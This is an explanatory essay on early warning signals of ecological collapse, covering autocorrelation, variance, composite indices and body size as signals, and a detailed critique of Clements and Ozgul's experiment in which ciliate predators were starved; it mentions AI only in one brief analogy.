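# Body size and population counts as combined warnings of collapse: protist experiments and the question for AI

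## What warning signals are and why body size might be one

An early warning signal is a measurable change that appears before a population collapses or another system shifts from one state to another. Ecologists have mostly looked for these signals in population counts, measuring how widely the counts swing and how long they take to recover after a disturbance. Fewer studies also measure the individuals themselves, especially their body size, because animals short of food may shrink before their numbers fall. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, tested this by slowly starving single-celled predators, and found that the most reliable warnings combined counts with size. A similar question arises for AI systems, where a developer can measure both what a system is able to do and what it tends to do when left to choose.

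### Critical slowing down

Most count-based signals rest on one idea from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Weather, disease and plain luck are always knocking a population away from its usual size, and a healthy population comes back. As conditions get worse, the pull back towards the usual size weakens and recovery takes longer. It fails altogether at a bifurcation, the point where a gradual change in conditions makes the existing state unstable or makes it vanish. Mathematicians call the lengthening recovery critical slowing down. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain its effects on a time series with a model of one line:

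x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x is the population's distance from its usual size, and a, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of that distance left one time step later. The noise is a new random shock at each step. Suppose a shock leaves the population 100 individuals short. If a is 0.5, the shortfall is 50 after one step and about 3 after five. If a is 0.9, the shortfall is 90 after one step and about 59 after five.

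As a rises towards 1, each count looks more like the one before it. The correlation between successive values, known as lag-1 autocorrelation, equals a in this model. The swings also get wider, because old shocks have not died away when new ones arrive. Each new shock is independent of the present state, so the variance of x must satisfy Var = a²·Var + (noise variance). Solving for Var gives the noise variance multiplied by 1/(1 − a²). This multiplier is 1.33 at a = 0.5, 5.26 at a = 0.9 and about 50 at a = 0.99. Much of the rise comes when a is already close to 1, which is a drawback for an early warning signal.

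The value of a depends on both the population and how often someone counts it. If deviations decay at a rate α and the observer counts at intervals of Δ, then a = e^(−αΔ). At a recovery rate of 0.1 per day, a is 0.90 in daily counts but only 0.05 in monthly ones, because the population has almost fully recovered from a shock by the next count. This is one reason slowing down is hard to see in sparse records.

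In a simulated harvested population, Scheffer and colleagues raised the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, close to the point of collapse. The standard deviation of the population rose from 0.016 to 0.091, and the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90. The signals are less clear in real data. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about climate tipping points, lists the conditions for trusting methods of this kind. The system must pass slowly through a bifurcation, the noise must be simple and small, the data must be good and frequent enough, and the pressure on the system must change slowly and in a consistent direction.

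According to the variance formula, more erratic weather raises the noise variance and therefore the variance of the population, even if a has not changed and no collapse is near. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, treat this as a serious source of false alarms. They also describe models in which recovery speeds up before a transition, so variance and autocorrelation fall. They consider even a correct signal to be evidence of growing instability, not a forecast of when the transition will happen.

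### Smooth and abrupt collapses

Populations can cross a bifurcation in more than one way. In a second paper, *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* (2016), Clements and Ozgul simulated two simple equations that show the relevant difference.

In the first, a population of size N grows at the rate r·N·(1 − N/K) and loses c·N to harvest, where r is the growth rate, K the carrying capacity (the size at which an unharvested population stops growing) and c the harvest rate. Without noise, the population settles where growth equals losses, at K(1 − c/r). With r = 1 and K = 100, that is 50 individuals when c is 0.5, 10 when c is 0.9, and none when c reaches 1. The recovery rate is r − c, so it reaches zero at the same harvest rate as the population. This smooth decline to extinction is called a transcritical bifurcation.

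The second equation replaces the harvest term with c·N²/(N² + h²), where h is the population size at which the harvest reaches half its maximum. Harvesters now take nearly the same number of individuals whether the population is large or medium-sized. With K still at 100 and h at 1, growth can replace at most about 25 individuals per unit of time, when the population is near 50. If the harvest rises just past 25, the only level at which the population can settle is close to zero, so it drops from half its carrying capacity to almost nothing. Reducing the harvest to 24 does not bring the population back; c has to fall to about 2. This is a fold bifurcation, also known as a saddle-node. Boettiger and Hastings explain in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) that a fixed point suddenly disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation, whereas it changes its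 stability in a transcritical one.

Clements and Ozgul think their starved predators probably went through a transcritical bifurcation. They could not rule out a fold bifurcation for some populations, since a predator may need a minimum density of prey and crash once the density drops below it. Slowing down precedes both kinds, so count-based signals are valid for either. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe the transcritical route to extinction as important but not catastrophic, and probably visible directly. If numbers are already falling smoothly towards zero, a warning signal is useful only if it appears before the decline is plain from the counts.

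Slowing down also doesn't prove that a bifurcation is coming. Boettiger and colleagues discuss a model of grazed prey in which variance and autocorrelation both rise while the population shifts smoothly from a higher level to a lower one. They also collect cases in which a population crashes with no slowing down beforehand.

### What ecologists compute from the counts

A leading indicator is a single quantity tracked over time in the hope of a warning. The starvation experiment used five that are calculated from population counts alone. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) defines them, and the one-line model gives a value for each at a = 0.5 and a = 0.9.

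| Indicator | Definition | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Correlation between each count and the one before | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Autoregressive coefficient | The a obtained by fitting the one-line model to the data | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Return rate | 1/a (some authors use 1 − a) | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Density ratio | Strength of slow fluctuations (0.05 cycles per step) divided by that of fast ones (0.5 cycles per step) | 7.5 | 37 |
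| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by the mean, here for a mean ten times the noise's standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The first three rows are close to being one indicator. Dakos and colleagues call autocorrelation and the autoregressive coefficient mathematically equivalent, and the return rate is the coefficient's inverse, so it falls when the others rise. In this model the density ratio also depends only on a. Four of the five indicators therefore measure the lengthening "memory" of the series, and only the coefficient of variation measures the width of its swings. Clements and Ozgul point out that the near-duplicates can give different results on short, noisy records, but this is because they handle bad data differently. They are still not independent evidence, which matters when indicators are added into a single index.

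Dividing the standard deviation by the mean matters when a population is shrinking, because the raw variance can fall as the population nears extinction. In the transcritical harvest model, the random shocks are proportional to population size, so a small population has small swings in absolute terms. For small shocks, raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the standard deviation by more than half but more than doubles the coefficient of variation.

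All five also need a series of observations over time. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite a rule of thumb of at least 30 to 50 observations for one decent estimate of variance or autocorrelation, while Clements and Ozgul had 20 daily counts per population.

### Why ciliates

The two main species in these experiments are ciliates, single-celled organisms that swim by beating the tiny hairs on their surface. *Paramecium caudatum* eats bacteria, and *Didinium nasutum* eats *Paramecium* and little else. Biologists have routinely studied the two genera together in the laboratory since G. F. Gause's work in the 1930s. In *Temperature alters the shape of predator–prey cycles through effects on underlying mechanisms*, DeLong and Lyon (2020) give the practical reasons: both organisms have short generations, need very little space and are easy to count, and the predator is specialised and interacts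 strongly with its prey. DeLong and Lyon followed whole populations in dishes holding six millilitres, and 18 days of sampling covered a full cycle of growth, decline and extinction.

The first advantage of studying protists is that they reproduce quickly. *Paramecium caudatum* has a generation time of about 23 hours under the conditions that Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high-throughput ecological experiment*. For *Didinium*, Clements and Ozgul equate ten days with roughly twenty generations. Twenty generations would take two centuries in an animal with a generation time of ten years.

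Replication matters at least as much. A microcosm, a small closed container holding a living population, costs little, so an experimenter can set up dozens, starve some and keep feeding the rest, then count how often a warning appears in each group. The true-positive rate is the share of collapsing populations that showed a warning before they collapsed. The false-positive rate is the share of stable populations that showed one. Neither rate means much alone, since a signal that was always present would precede every collapse but also appear in every stable population.

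Wild records seldom provide a false-positive rate, which is how often warning signals appear in populations that don't collapse. Researchers tend to pick a historical series because it ended in a collapse, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn that this selection alone can produce rising indicators, because large chance fluctuations may have helped cause the collapse. Experiments can avoid this problem by including tubes of well-fed *Didinium* as controls.

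Lowering the threshold for sounding the alarm raises the rates of both true and false alarms. Boettiger and colleagues recommend plotting one rate against the other across all thresholds and measuring the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for a coin toss. Where to set the threshold depends on costs. Du Plessis and colleagues add that if a protective action costs nothing, nobody needs a warning before taking it.

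### Body size as a different kind of signal

Autocorrelation and variance are calculated from a series of counts, whereas size is measured on each individual and responds to what that individual has been eating. Clements and Ozgul describe how, when food gets scarcer, individuals lose mass, smaller individuals reproduce less, and the population's growth rate drops until deaths exceed births. Biologists call a trait plastic when it changes with conditions, during an organism's life or across a few generations, without genetic change. Size in *Didinium* is very plastic. DeLong, Hanley and Vasseur (2014), in *Predator–prey dynamics and the plasticity of predator body size*, report a tenfold range. A model in which body size shifts to match an individual's demand for resources to the supply fitted their data well. Its parameters could stay fixed throughout, which they take as a sign that evolution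 was not involved.

Clements and Ozgul also expect a different signal in the size data, a trend rather than critical slowing down. Mean size should fall before a collapse, and the spread of sizes may widen, as it could if only some individuals get to the remaining food. Size reflects past conditions, since a thin animal is thin because of conditions in the preceding weeks; Clements and Ozgul use the term "memory statistic" for this. A practical advantage is that mean size can be estimated from one day's sample of individuals, while autocorrelation requires data from more than one day.

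This responsiveness is also a weakness, because body size may measure the stress on a population and not how close the population is to collapse. In the first harvest model, c is the stress and r − c is the margin that remains. Under the same stress, c = 0.5, a population with a growth rate of 1 has a margin of 0.5, while one with a growth rate of 0.6 has a margin of 0.1. If size responded only to c, individuals in the two populations would be equally small, even though the second population would recover from a shock five times more slowly.

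Body size can change when no collapse is approaching. Hewett (1980), in *Prey-dependent Cell Size in a Protozoan Predator*, fed *Didinium* on five species of *Paramecium*. Cells averaged 910,000 cubic micrometres on *P. caudatum* and 560,000 on the smaller *P. tetraurelia*, so a change of prey alone can make the predator more than a third smaller. Griffiths, Petchey and colleagues (2017), in *Linking intraspecific trait variation to community abundance dynamics improves ecological predictability*, studied another pair of ciliates, *Colpidium* and its predator *Stentor*. The prey shrank when predators were abundant, and predators then ate fewer of them. This shrinking looks more like a defence than a sign of collapse, and every population lasted the full 82 days of the study.

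But Griffiths and colleagues also have evidence that supports using body size as a signal. When they let traits and abundance influence each other in their population model, the share of variation it explained rose from 34% to 57%. Size was feeding back into births and deaths, as the chain from hunger to falling growth requires. A trait that helps set the growth rate carries some information about the margin, at least where food limits the population.

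Starvation experiments cannot easily separate the two readings. The experimenter steadily cuts the food to nothing, so stress rises as the margin shrinks, and the comparison populations are fully fed. A measure that tracked only hunger, and not stability, would distinguish the starving tubes from the fed ones very well. A harder test would compare the starving populations with ones that go hungry but survive, for instance on rations cut by half and then held there.

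## How several signals are added into one index

Body size is measured in micrometres, while autocorrelation is a number between −1 and 1, so both must be put on a common scale before they can be meaningfully added. Drake and Griffen (2010) proposed a simple way to do this in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*. Clements and Ozgul later used it to build the 127 indices they compared.

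### The calculation

Suppose an ecologist has recorded an indicator w every day from day 1 to today, day t. Clements and Ozgul describe the procedure as follows.

1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of w over all days from 1 to t.
2. Subtract this running mean from today's value and divide by the running standard deviation. The result, z, measures how unusual today's value is for this population.
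3. Multiply z by −1 if theory predicts that the indicator will fall before a collapse, as it does for body size and return rate.
4. Add up the z values of all the indicators. The sum is today's composite index.
5. Calculate the running mean and standard deviation of the index itself, and declare a warning if today's index is more than 1 or 2 standard deviations above its running mean.

Ecologists write the two thresholds as 1σ and 2σ. The example below applies the procedure to eight days of invented data, with the standardized values in brackets. The first day has no standard deviation, so its standardized values are set to zero.

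| Day | Coefficient of variation | Autocorrelation | Mean size, µm (sign reversed) | Index | Index above its running mean, in σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 (0) | 0.30 (0) | 80 (0) | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.22 (0.71) | 0.26 (−0.71) | 81 (−0.71) | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0.20 (−0.58) | 0.32 (0.87) | 79 (1.00) | 1.30 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.18 (−1.22) | 0.34 (1.02) | 80 (0) | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 0.21 (0.54) | 0.28 (−0.63) | 81 (−0.96) | −1.05 | −1.02 |
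| 6 | 0.19 (−0.71) | 0.31 (0.29) | 79 (1.12) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.20 (0) | 0.29 (−0.38) | 80 (0) | −0.38 | −0.41 |
| 8 | 0.23 (1.64) | 0.36 (1.62) | 78 (1.69) | 4.95 | 2.28 |

On day 8 the coefficient of variation is 0.23. Its eight values average 0.2038 with a standard deviation of 0.0160, which gives a z of 1.64. The other two indicators are about equally unusual, and none of the three reaches 2. But the index is 2.28 standard deviations above its running mean, which triggers a 2σ warning. If the ecologist had applied the same procedure to each indicator separately, the highest would have reached only 1.75. During the first week the random fluctuations partly cancelled in the sum, whereas on day 8 all three indicators moved in the expected direction. The 1σ threshold would also have produced a false alarm on day 3, from scatter alone.

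Drake and Griffen tested their indices on water fleas (*Daphnia magna*). They found that four indicators all showed evidence of the coming bifurcation as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, beforehand. Two composite indices made the collapse even more predictable.

### When adding helps

Take k indicators, each of which rises by δ before a collapse, where δ is measured in units of the indicator's own random scatter. Let ρ be the correlation between the random errors of any two of them. The sum then rises by kδ. Its variance is k + k(k−1)ρ, because each indicator contributes 1 and each pair contributes 2ρ. Dividing the rise by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the index:

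signal-to-noise ratio = δ·√(k/(1 + (k−1)ρ))

With three indicators and δ = 1, the ratio is 1.04 at ρ = 0.9 and 1.46 at ρ = 0.2. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the threshold is set so that 10% of stable populations give a false alarm. One indicator alone would then detect 39% of collapses. Three indicators would detect only 40% at ρ = 0.9, but 57% at ρ = 0.2.

The fraction under the square root is the number of independent indicators that would perform equally well. It is 1.07 at ρ = 0.9 and 2.14 at ρ = 0.2, and it never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even a hundred indicators are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for estimates of any kind and found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

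Adding the four count-based indicators that all measure memory is close to the ρ = 0.9 case. Body size is measured separately, and its errors may be largely unrelated to those in the autocorrelation. This is the statistical argument for including it, though a shared cause such as a change in temperature could still disturb both.

The formula assumes that every indicator carries a signal. If one indicator has δ = 1 and the other is pure noise, the sum rises by 1 but its standard deviation grows to √2, so the ratio drops to 0.71. At a 10% false-positive rate, the share of collapses caught falls from 39% to 28%. If an independent second indicator has a signal x times as strong as the first, adding it improves the ratio only when (1 + x)/√2 exceeds 1, which requires x to be above 0.41. Standardizing does not prevent this problem, because it gives a useless indicator the same scatter as a good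 one, and therefore the same influence on the index unless the analyst chooses unequal weights.

This may have been a problem in the water-flea study itself. Boettiger (2011), in *Warning Signals in Ecological Systems*, a set of notes on rereading the paper, pointed out that the main results came from pooled data on 30 deteriorating populations and 30 controls. For single populations, by Boettiger's reading of the supplement, every indicator except the coefficient of variation was wrong more often than right. Drake and Griffen still added the indicators together. Their pooled result remains good evidence that slowing down occurred, but a conservation manager usually has only one population to watch.

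### Either alarm or both

An observer can also give each indicator its own alarm and combine the alarms rather than add the measurements. Suppose two independent alarms each have a true-positive rate of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. Under an "either" rule, a collapse goes unnoticed only if both alarms miss it, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Under a "both" rule, a false warning occurs only if both alarms are wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The table also gives the net score, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and the number of warnings among 1,000 populations of which 100 are heading for collapse.

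| Rule | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Net score | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 70 | 90 |
| Either alarm | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 91 | 171 |
| Both alarms | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 49 | 9 |

"Either" has the best net score, but only 35% of its warnings are correct, compared with 84% for "both". The net score weights the two rates equally, and when collapses are rare, even a modest false-positive rate produces more false warnings than true ones. The better rule depends on how common collapses are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

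Researchers have used both rules. *Global assessment of early warning signs that temperature could undergo regime shifts* cites an analysis in which at least one of four indicators detected the known tipping point in 14 of 16 time series, but warns that using several indicators this way probably also increases false positives. If four independent indicators each had a false-positive rate of 0.1, the chance of at least one false positive would be 0.34. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, a study of currency markets, instead requires three indicators to be statistically significant over the same period.

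Adding the measurements usually works better than the "either" and "both" rules, because an alarm doesn't record how far an indicator went past its threshold. With normally distributed noise and the same two indicators, the sum catches 95% of collapses at a false-positive rate of 0.19, compared with 91% for the "either" rule. At a false-positive rate of 0.01, it catches 59%, compared with 49% for the "both" rule. The "either" rule does better if each collapse affects only one of the indicators. It would then catch 73% of collapses and the sum 66%, because the unaffected indicator would add only noise to the sum.

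### Limits of a running threshold

The threshold in step 5 has a peculiar property, because the running mean and standard deviation include today's value. An extreme value therefore raises the bar that it has to clear. The extreme case is an index that has stayed at exactly the same level for n − 1 observations and then jumps by h. The mean rises by h/n, which leaves the new value h(n−1)/n above it, and the standard deviation becomes h/√n. The deviation in standard deviations is therefore

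(n−1)/√n

whatever the size of the jump. Any scatter among the earlier values makes it smaller. The limit is 0.71 for two observations, 1.15 for three, 1.79 for five and 2.04 for six. A 1σ alarm is therefore impossible before the third observation and a 2σ alarm before the sixth, even if the population is collapsing.

*EWSmethods*, a CRAN package for the statistical language R that ecologists now use, has this limit. It calculates the composite index in *R/w_composite_ews_fn.R*, using a running mean and standard deviation from *R/w_composite_ews_helper_fns.R* (2024) that cover all values up to and including the current one. In the package's printed example, the second index value is −0.7071, which is −(2−1)/√2. The function also skips a "burn-in" period, so by default the first index value comes at the fifth data point. The sixth index value, the first that can trigger a 2σ alarm, comes at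 the tenth. In a series of 20 daily counts, nearly half the record would pass before an alarm was possible.

The code also differs from the published description in how it calculates return rate. The description inverts the autoregressive coefficient directly, but the *R/w_composite_ews_fn.R* function standardizes it first. Standardized values are often close to zero, so their inverses can be very large, and they change sign when the coefficient crosses its own average. The function is a later adaptation, so this isn't evidence of an error in the 2016 analysis, but anyone using this version to add return rate to an index should check the values.

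A high index also makes the next warning harder to trigger. If the index in the invented table stayed at 4.95 on day 9, it would be only 1.68 standard deviations above its running mean, and the warning would stop. For the warning to continue, the index would have to rise to about 6.7. O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, had this problem when they applied a composite index to the pandemic. One wave of infections often masked the next, so they cut the data at the end of each wave and restarted the calculation. Each restart adds another initial period in which no alarm can occur.

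The package counts threshold crossings as a warning only if at least two occur in a row. This rule comes from *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* (Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard, 2019), which simulated North Sea cod after a reduction in fishing and looked for signals that the stock was about to recover. For the slowest reduction, an index combining the autoregressive coefficient and the spread of body sizes gave a 2σ signal in over 86% of the recovering populations and 13% of the others. Requiring signals in two consecutive years changed these figures to as much as 83% and 7%, removing nearly half of the false positives while losing few true ones, although the signals came somewhat later. A longer record from before the change in fishing improved both rates. Drake and Griffen had also stressed the need for good baseline data, because when they had no reference populations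 for comparison, temporary fluctuations before conditions began to worsen had weakened their signals.

Long records make false alarms more likely, because any fluctuating index will eventually cross a fixed threshold by chance. If successive values were independent and normally distributed, a stable population would exceed 2σ on about 2.3% of days, which gives a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days and 90% in 100 days. Successive values of a real index are correlated, so false alarms build up more slowly. Clements and Ozgul call the fixed threshold "untenable" for long series and suggest raising it with the length of the record, but they did not test this. Under the same assumptions as above, keeping the chance of a false alarm at 10% would require a threshold of about 2.6σ for 20 days and 3.1σ for 100.

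### Other ways to combine series

Masuda, Aihara and MacLaren (2024), in *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes*, select signals before combining them. They treat a system as a network whose nodes could be species or regions, and average the variance over a chosen set of nodes. To choose the set, they measure this average at two levels of stress and calculate

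d = |μ₁ − μ₂|/√(var₁ + var₂)

where μ is the mean of the signal at each level and var is its variance. A large d means that the signal responds strongly to stress compared with its own uncertainty. In a model with two nodes, one node alone had a d of 2.58. Averaging it with a node whose d was 2.50 gave 3.40, and with a node at 1.27 it gave 2.78. When the partner was a noisy node at 0.97, the average scored 2.12, which is worse than the good node alone. This fits the 41% rule, as 1.27 is 49% of 2.58 and 0.97 is 38%. The rule is only approximate here, because Masuda and colleagues average raw variances, so a noisier node gets more influence than it would in a standardized sum.

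They also show why the node that fluctuates most is not necessarily the best one to watch. The relative error of a variance estimated from L independent observations is √(2/(L−1)) at every node, or 32% with 20 observations, so a larger variance has a proportionally larger error. In a simulated network of 50 nodes, the pair with the highest d was the eighth best of 1,225 possible pairs at tracking the rise in stress, although averaging all 50 nodes worked better still. The method needs data from two levels of stress, preferably with one fairly close to the tipping point, which a manager facing a population's first collapse is unlikely to have. Choosing nodes also doesn't help if the system never slows down. In simulations where random noise or a sudden push caused the shift, no set of nodes gave a useful warning.

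Extra statistics from the same nodes do not seem to help much either. Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025), in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, tested whether averaged variances could be improved by adding the covariance between nodes, which measures how far they fluctuate together. Adding covariance generally made the signal worse. In one chain of four nodes, including the covariance between the two nodes with the best pair of variances reduced d from 7.77 to 6.84.

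Laitinen and Lahti (2022), in *Probabilistic Multivariate Early Warning Signals*, use one probabilistic model for all the series instead of calculating a separate indicator for each. The model assumes that the series share a single autocorrelation, which changes smoothly over time, and estimates it from all the data at once. It then gives the probability that autocorrelation is rising, which replaces the running threshold. They tested the model on simulated communities of plants and pollinators in which the pollinators' growth rates gradually fell. With the expected false-positive rate set at 10%, the shared model detected 71% of the approaching collapses on average. Averaging the autocorrelations of the individual species detected 51%, and using only the highest one detected 31%. The advantage was greatest in short records. With 50 time points, the model still detected about half of the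 collapses, while the alternatives did little better than chance.

When only one or two of the ten species were under stress, the shared model had no clear advantage. It also cannot identify which species are in danger. Laitinen and Lahti present the model as a proof of concept, tested on one simulated ecosystem. It would be a poor fit for body size, because the expected signal is a downward trend. Drake and Griffen's index can include any measurement, as long as there is a reason to expect it to move in a particular direction before a collapse.

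## The 2016 experiment: starving populations of Didinium

Drake and Griffen had built their index only from abundance statistics. Clements and Ozgul used the same method but added the mean and standard deviation of body size. They then starved *Didinium* at three different rates to test whether the indices that included size gave better warnings than those that didn't.

### Sixty tubes

Clements and Ozgul began the experiment with 60 plastic tubes, 15 for each of four feeding regimes. Each tube held 10 millilitres of sterile medium, about 300 *Paramecium* and about three *Didinium*. They added about 300 more *Paramecium* every day. In preliminary trials, a *Didinium* population could readily eat that many in 24 hours, so uneaten prey would not build up and the daily addition controlled the food supply.

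On day 18 the researchers began to cut the daily ration in three of the groups. It fell at a steady rate from 300 to zero, over 20 days in the slow group, 15 in the medium group and 10 in the fast group. The constant group, the control, still received 300 a day until the experiment ended on day 45.

After the first six days, the researchers took one millilitre, a tenth of the contents, from every tube each day. They counted the *Didinium* in each sample by eye under a microscope, then passed the sample through an imaging flow cytometer, an instrument that photographs cells as they stream past a camera, and measured each cell's width digitally. *Didinium* is roughly cylindrical, so its width looks the same whichever way the cell is facing. Width understates changes in volume, though. If a cell keeps its proportions, a 20% drop in width cuts its volume by about half (0.8³ = 0.51).

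They threw each sample away, which made room for the next day's prey but removed a tenth of the predators. A population therefore had to grow by about 11% a day to stay the same size. This rate of loss was the same in all four groups, so it can't explain the differences between them.

A bigger difficulty is that each sample contained so few cells. Clements and Ozgul report about five *Didinium* per millilitre once the populations had grown, or about 50 in a tube and five in a sample. If the cells were evenly mixed, chance alone would give the daily count a standard deviation of 2.1, so counts of three and seven could easily come from an unchanged population. With only ten cells left in the tube, the average count would be one and its standard deviation 0.95. The coefficient of variation due to sampling would have risen from 42% to 95%. A shrinking population therefore pushes this indicator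 up even without critical slowing down, because there are fewer cells to count.

Small samples also affect the size data. The standard deviation of cell size has a relative error of about 35% when estimated from five cells, and it can't be estimated from one. Mean size is less affected, because even one or two cells give some indication of whether the population is well fed.

### Dating the collapse

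The predators failed to establish in 23 of the 60 tubes, but these failures came in the first six days, long before the rations changed, so they shouldn't bias the comparison. All 26 starved populations that established had died out by day 45. Clements and Ozgul declared a population extinct after two daily samples in a row without a single *Didinium*, and dated the extinction to the first of these. This rule can declare extinction slightly too early. If five cells remained in a tube, a sample would miss them all 59% of the time, and two in a row would miss them 35% of the time.

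However, the warnings had to come before a bifurcation, not just before extinction, so Clements and Ozgul also had to date each population's bifurcation. They took their criterion from Drake and Griffen. They divided each day's count by the previous day's to get the realized growth rate, which is 1 when a population exactly replaces itself, and drew a smooth curve through these noisy ratios. The bifurcation was the point where the curve dropped below 1 and stayed there until the population died out.

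| Group | Food reaches zero | Tubes | Populations established | Appeared to cross a bifurcation | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | never | 15 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Slow | day 38 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | day 33 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast | day 28 | 15 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

The criterion detected a bifurcation in only 16 of the 26 populations that starved to death. Clements and Ozgul attributed the misses to the extra noise from counting a tenth of each tube, and excluded those ten populations. They also excluded the one control that seemed to have crossed the threshold. Both decisions are understandable, since a warning cannot be timed against an undated event, but they probably make the results look better. The ten excluded collapses may well have had the noisiest counts, and the excluded control was the one that looked most like a population in trouble.

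The criterion also measures something slightly different from a bifurcation. In the smooth harvest model described earlier, raising the harvest rate from 0.5 to 0.9 shrinks the population from 50 to 10. The realized growth rate is below 1 throughout that decline, but the bifurcation comes only when the harvest rate reaches 1. The bifurcation depends on whether a very small population could still grow, which counts from a larger, declining population do not show directly. The dates in the experiment are probably closer to the start of the final decline. That date is more useful for a warning, because an alarm that comes before it also comes before the visible fall in numbers.

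### Scores at two thresholds

Clements and Ozgul tested all 127 possible combinations of the seven indicators as indices, including each indicator alone. For each starved population, they used the last 20 daily observations before its bifurcation. For the controls, they used a period of the same length, from day 12 to day 32. They ignored everything before day 12, when the populations were still settling down. A single alarm at any point in the period counted as a warning.

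Mean cell width fell fastest where food declined fastest, and the spread of widths grew most in the group whose food declined slowly. Clements and Ozgul had suggested that unequal access to food might widen the spread, and a slow decline gives such differences more time to develop.

At the 1σ threshold the indices were not much use, because more than half of the controls produced a warning. This is unsurprising, since a series of 20 independent, normally distributed values would exceed a fixed 1σ line at least once 97% of the time. At 2σ, the false-positive rate fell to about 10%, while the best indices still detected up to 65% of the collapses. The index that performed best across all three groups was the sum of the coefficient of variation, mean size and the standard deviation of size.

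The best net scores were about 0.7 in the slow group and about 0.6 in the fast group, and Clements and Ozgul conclude that slower collapses were easier to forecast. But their simulations of harvested populations, with 100 runs at each of 11 rates of forcing, generally gave the opposite result when all the series had the same length. Faster forcing produced stronger count-based signals because it moved the system further from its starting condition in the time available. Slow forcing had the advantage only when it also supplied a longer record, and in the experiment every series was supposed to have 20 points.

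Body size might account for the discrepancy, since the simulations did not include it, but the difference between 0.7 and 0.6 may also be too small to need an explanation. The slow group had only five populations, so its true-positive rate could change only in steps of 0.2. With ten controls, the false-positive rate could change only in steps of 0.1. A score of 0.7 fits four detected collapses out of five and one false alarm out of ten (0.8 − 0.1). In the fast group, five detected collapses out of seven and the same single false alarm give 0.61. One more missed collapse in the slow group would have lowered its score to 0.5, below the fast group's.

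### What 16 collapses can establish

Pooling the three groups gives more precise estimates, but they are still quite uncertain. A true-positive rate of 65% corresponds to about 10 of the 16 collapses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 85%. One false alarm in ten controls is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from under 1% to 45%.

The excluded populations add to the uncertainty. With the ten undated collapses included, the index would have caught between 10 of 26 (38%), if it had missed all ten, and 20 of 26 (77%), if it had caught them all. If the excluded control had also set off an alarm, the false-positive rate would have been 2 in 11 (18%).

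Even so, a single index chosen in advance would have passed a reasonable test with these numbers. If its 11 alarms had fallen at random among the 26 populations analysed, there would have been only about a 1% chance of at least ten landing among the 16 collapsing populations.

But Clements and Ozgul chose the index after scoring all 127, and they reported its score on the same populations they had used to choose it. If the indices were all worthless and independent of one another, at least one would do this well about 75% of the time. They are far from independent, because they are all combinations of the same seven indicators, so the true chance is somewhere between 1% and 75%.

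Selection also inflates the score of an index that does work. With true- and false-positive rates of 0.625 and 0.1, the pooled net score is 0.525, and its standard error is

√(0.625 × 0.375/16 + 0.1 × 0.9/10) = 0.15

If ten independent indices were equally good, the best score among them would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. If the 127 overlapping indices amounted to ten independent ones, which is only a guess, the best score would be too high by more than 0.2, which is a large part of 0.525.

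The usual remedy is to choose the index using some populations and test it on others, but 16 collapses in three groups are too few to split well. Testing it on new populations would be better. Baruah, Clements and colleagues (2018), in *When do shifts in trait dynamics precede population declines?*, and Arkilanian, Clements and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of time series length and resolution...*, reused the data from the starved populations to ask other questions. Their results can't count as replications, because any quirk of the original data would carry over.

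### How much body size contributed

The case for body size rests partly on how often the best indices included a measure of size. About 60% of the 20 best indices at 1σ did, as did 85% of the 20 best at 2σ. These percentages are less impressive given that 76% of all 127 indices included size. The five count-based indicators can form only 31 combinations (2⁵ − 1), and the other 96 indices contain mean size, the standard deviation of size, or both.

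Picking 20 indices at random would therefore yield about 15 that include a size measure. At 1σ, 12 of the best 20 included one, so size was slightly less common among them than in the whole set. At 2σ, 17 did, and a random draw would include at least that many 22% of the time. On this comparison, size looks unhelpful at 1σ and only mildly helpful at 2σ.

The ranking that Clements and Ozgul published contains better evidence than the percentages they drew from it. Of the top 20 indices at 2σ, 17 include size, and all 17 use *mean* size. Mean size appears in only 64 of the 127 indices overall, so its share rises from 50% in the whole set to 85% in the top 20. Twenty indices drawn at random would include that many less than one time in a thousand. The 20 indices are not independent, however, because they share components and were tested on the same 16 collapses. If mean size happened to work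 in these tubes, it would raise the rank of every index that included it. Still, the ranking is what one would expect if mean size carried a real signal.

The top five at 2σ were:

1. coefficient of variation, mean size and standard deviation of size
2. mean size and standard deviation of size
3. autoregressive coefficient and both size measures
4. density ratio and both size measures
5. autocorrelation and mean size

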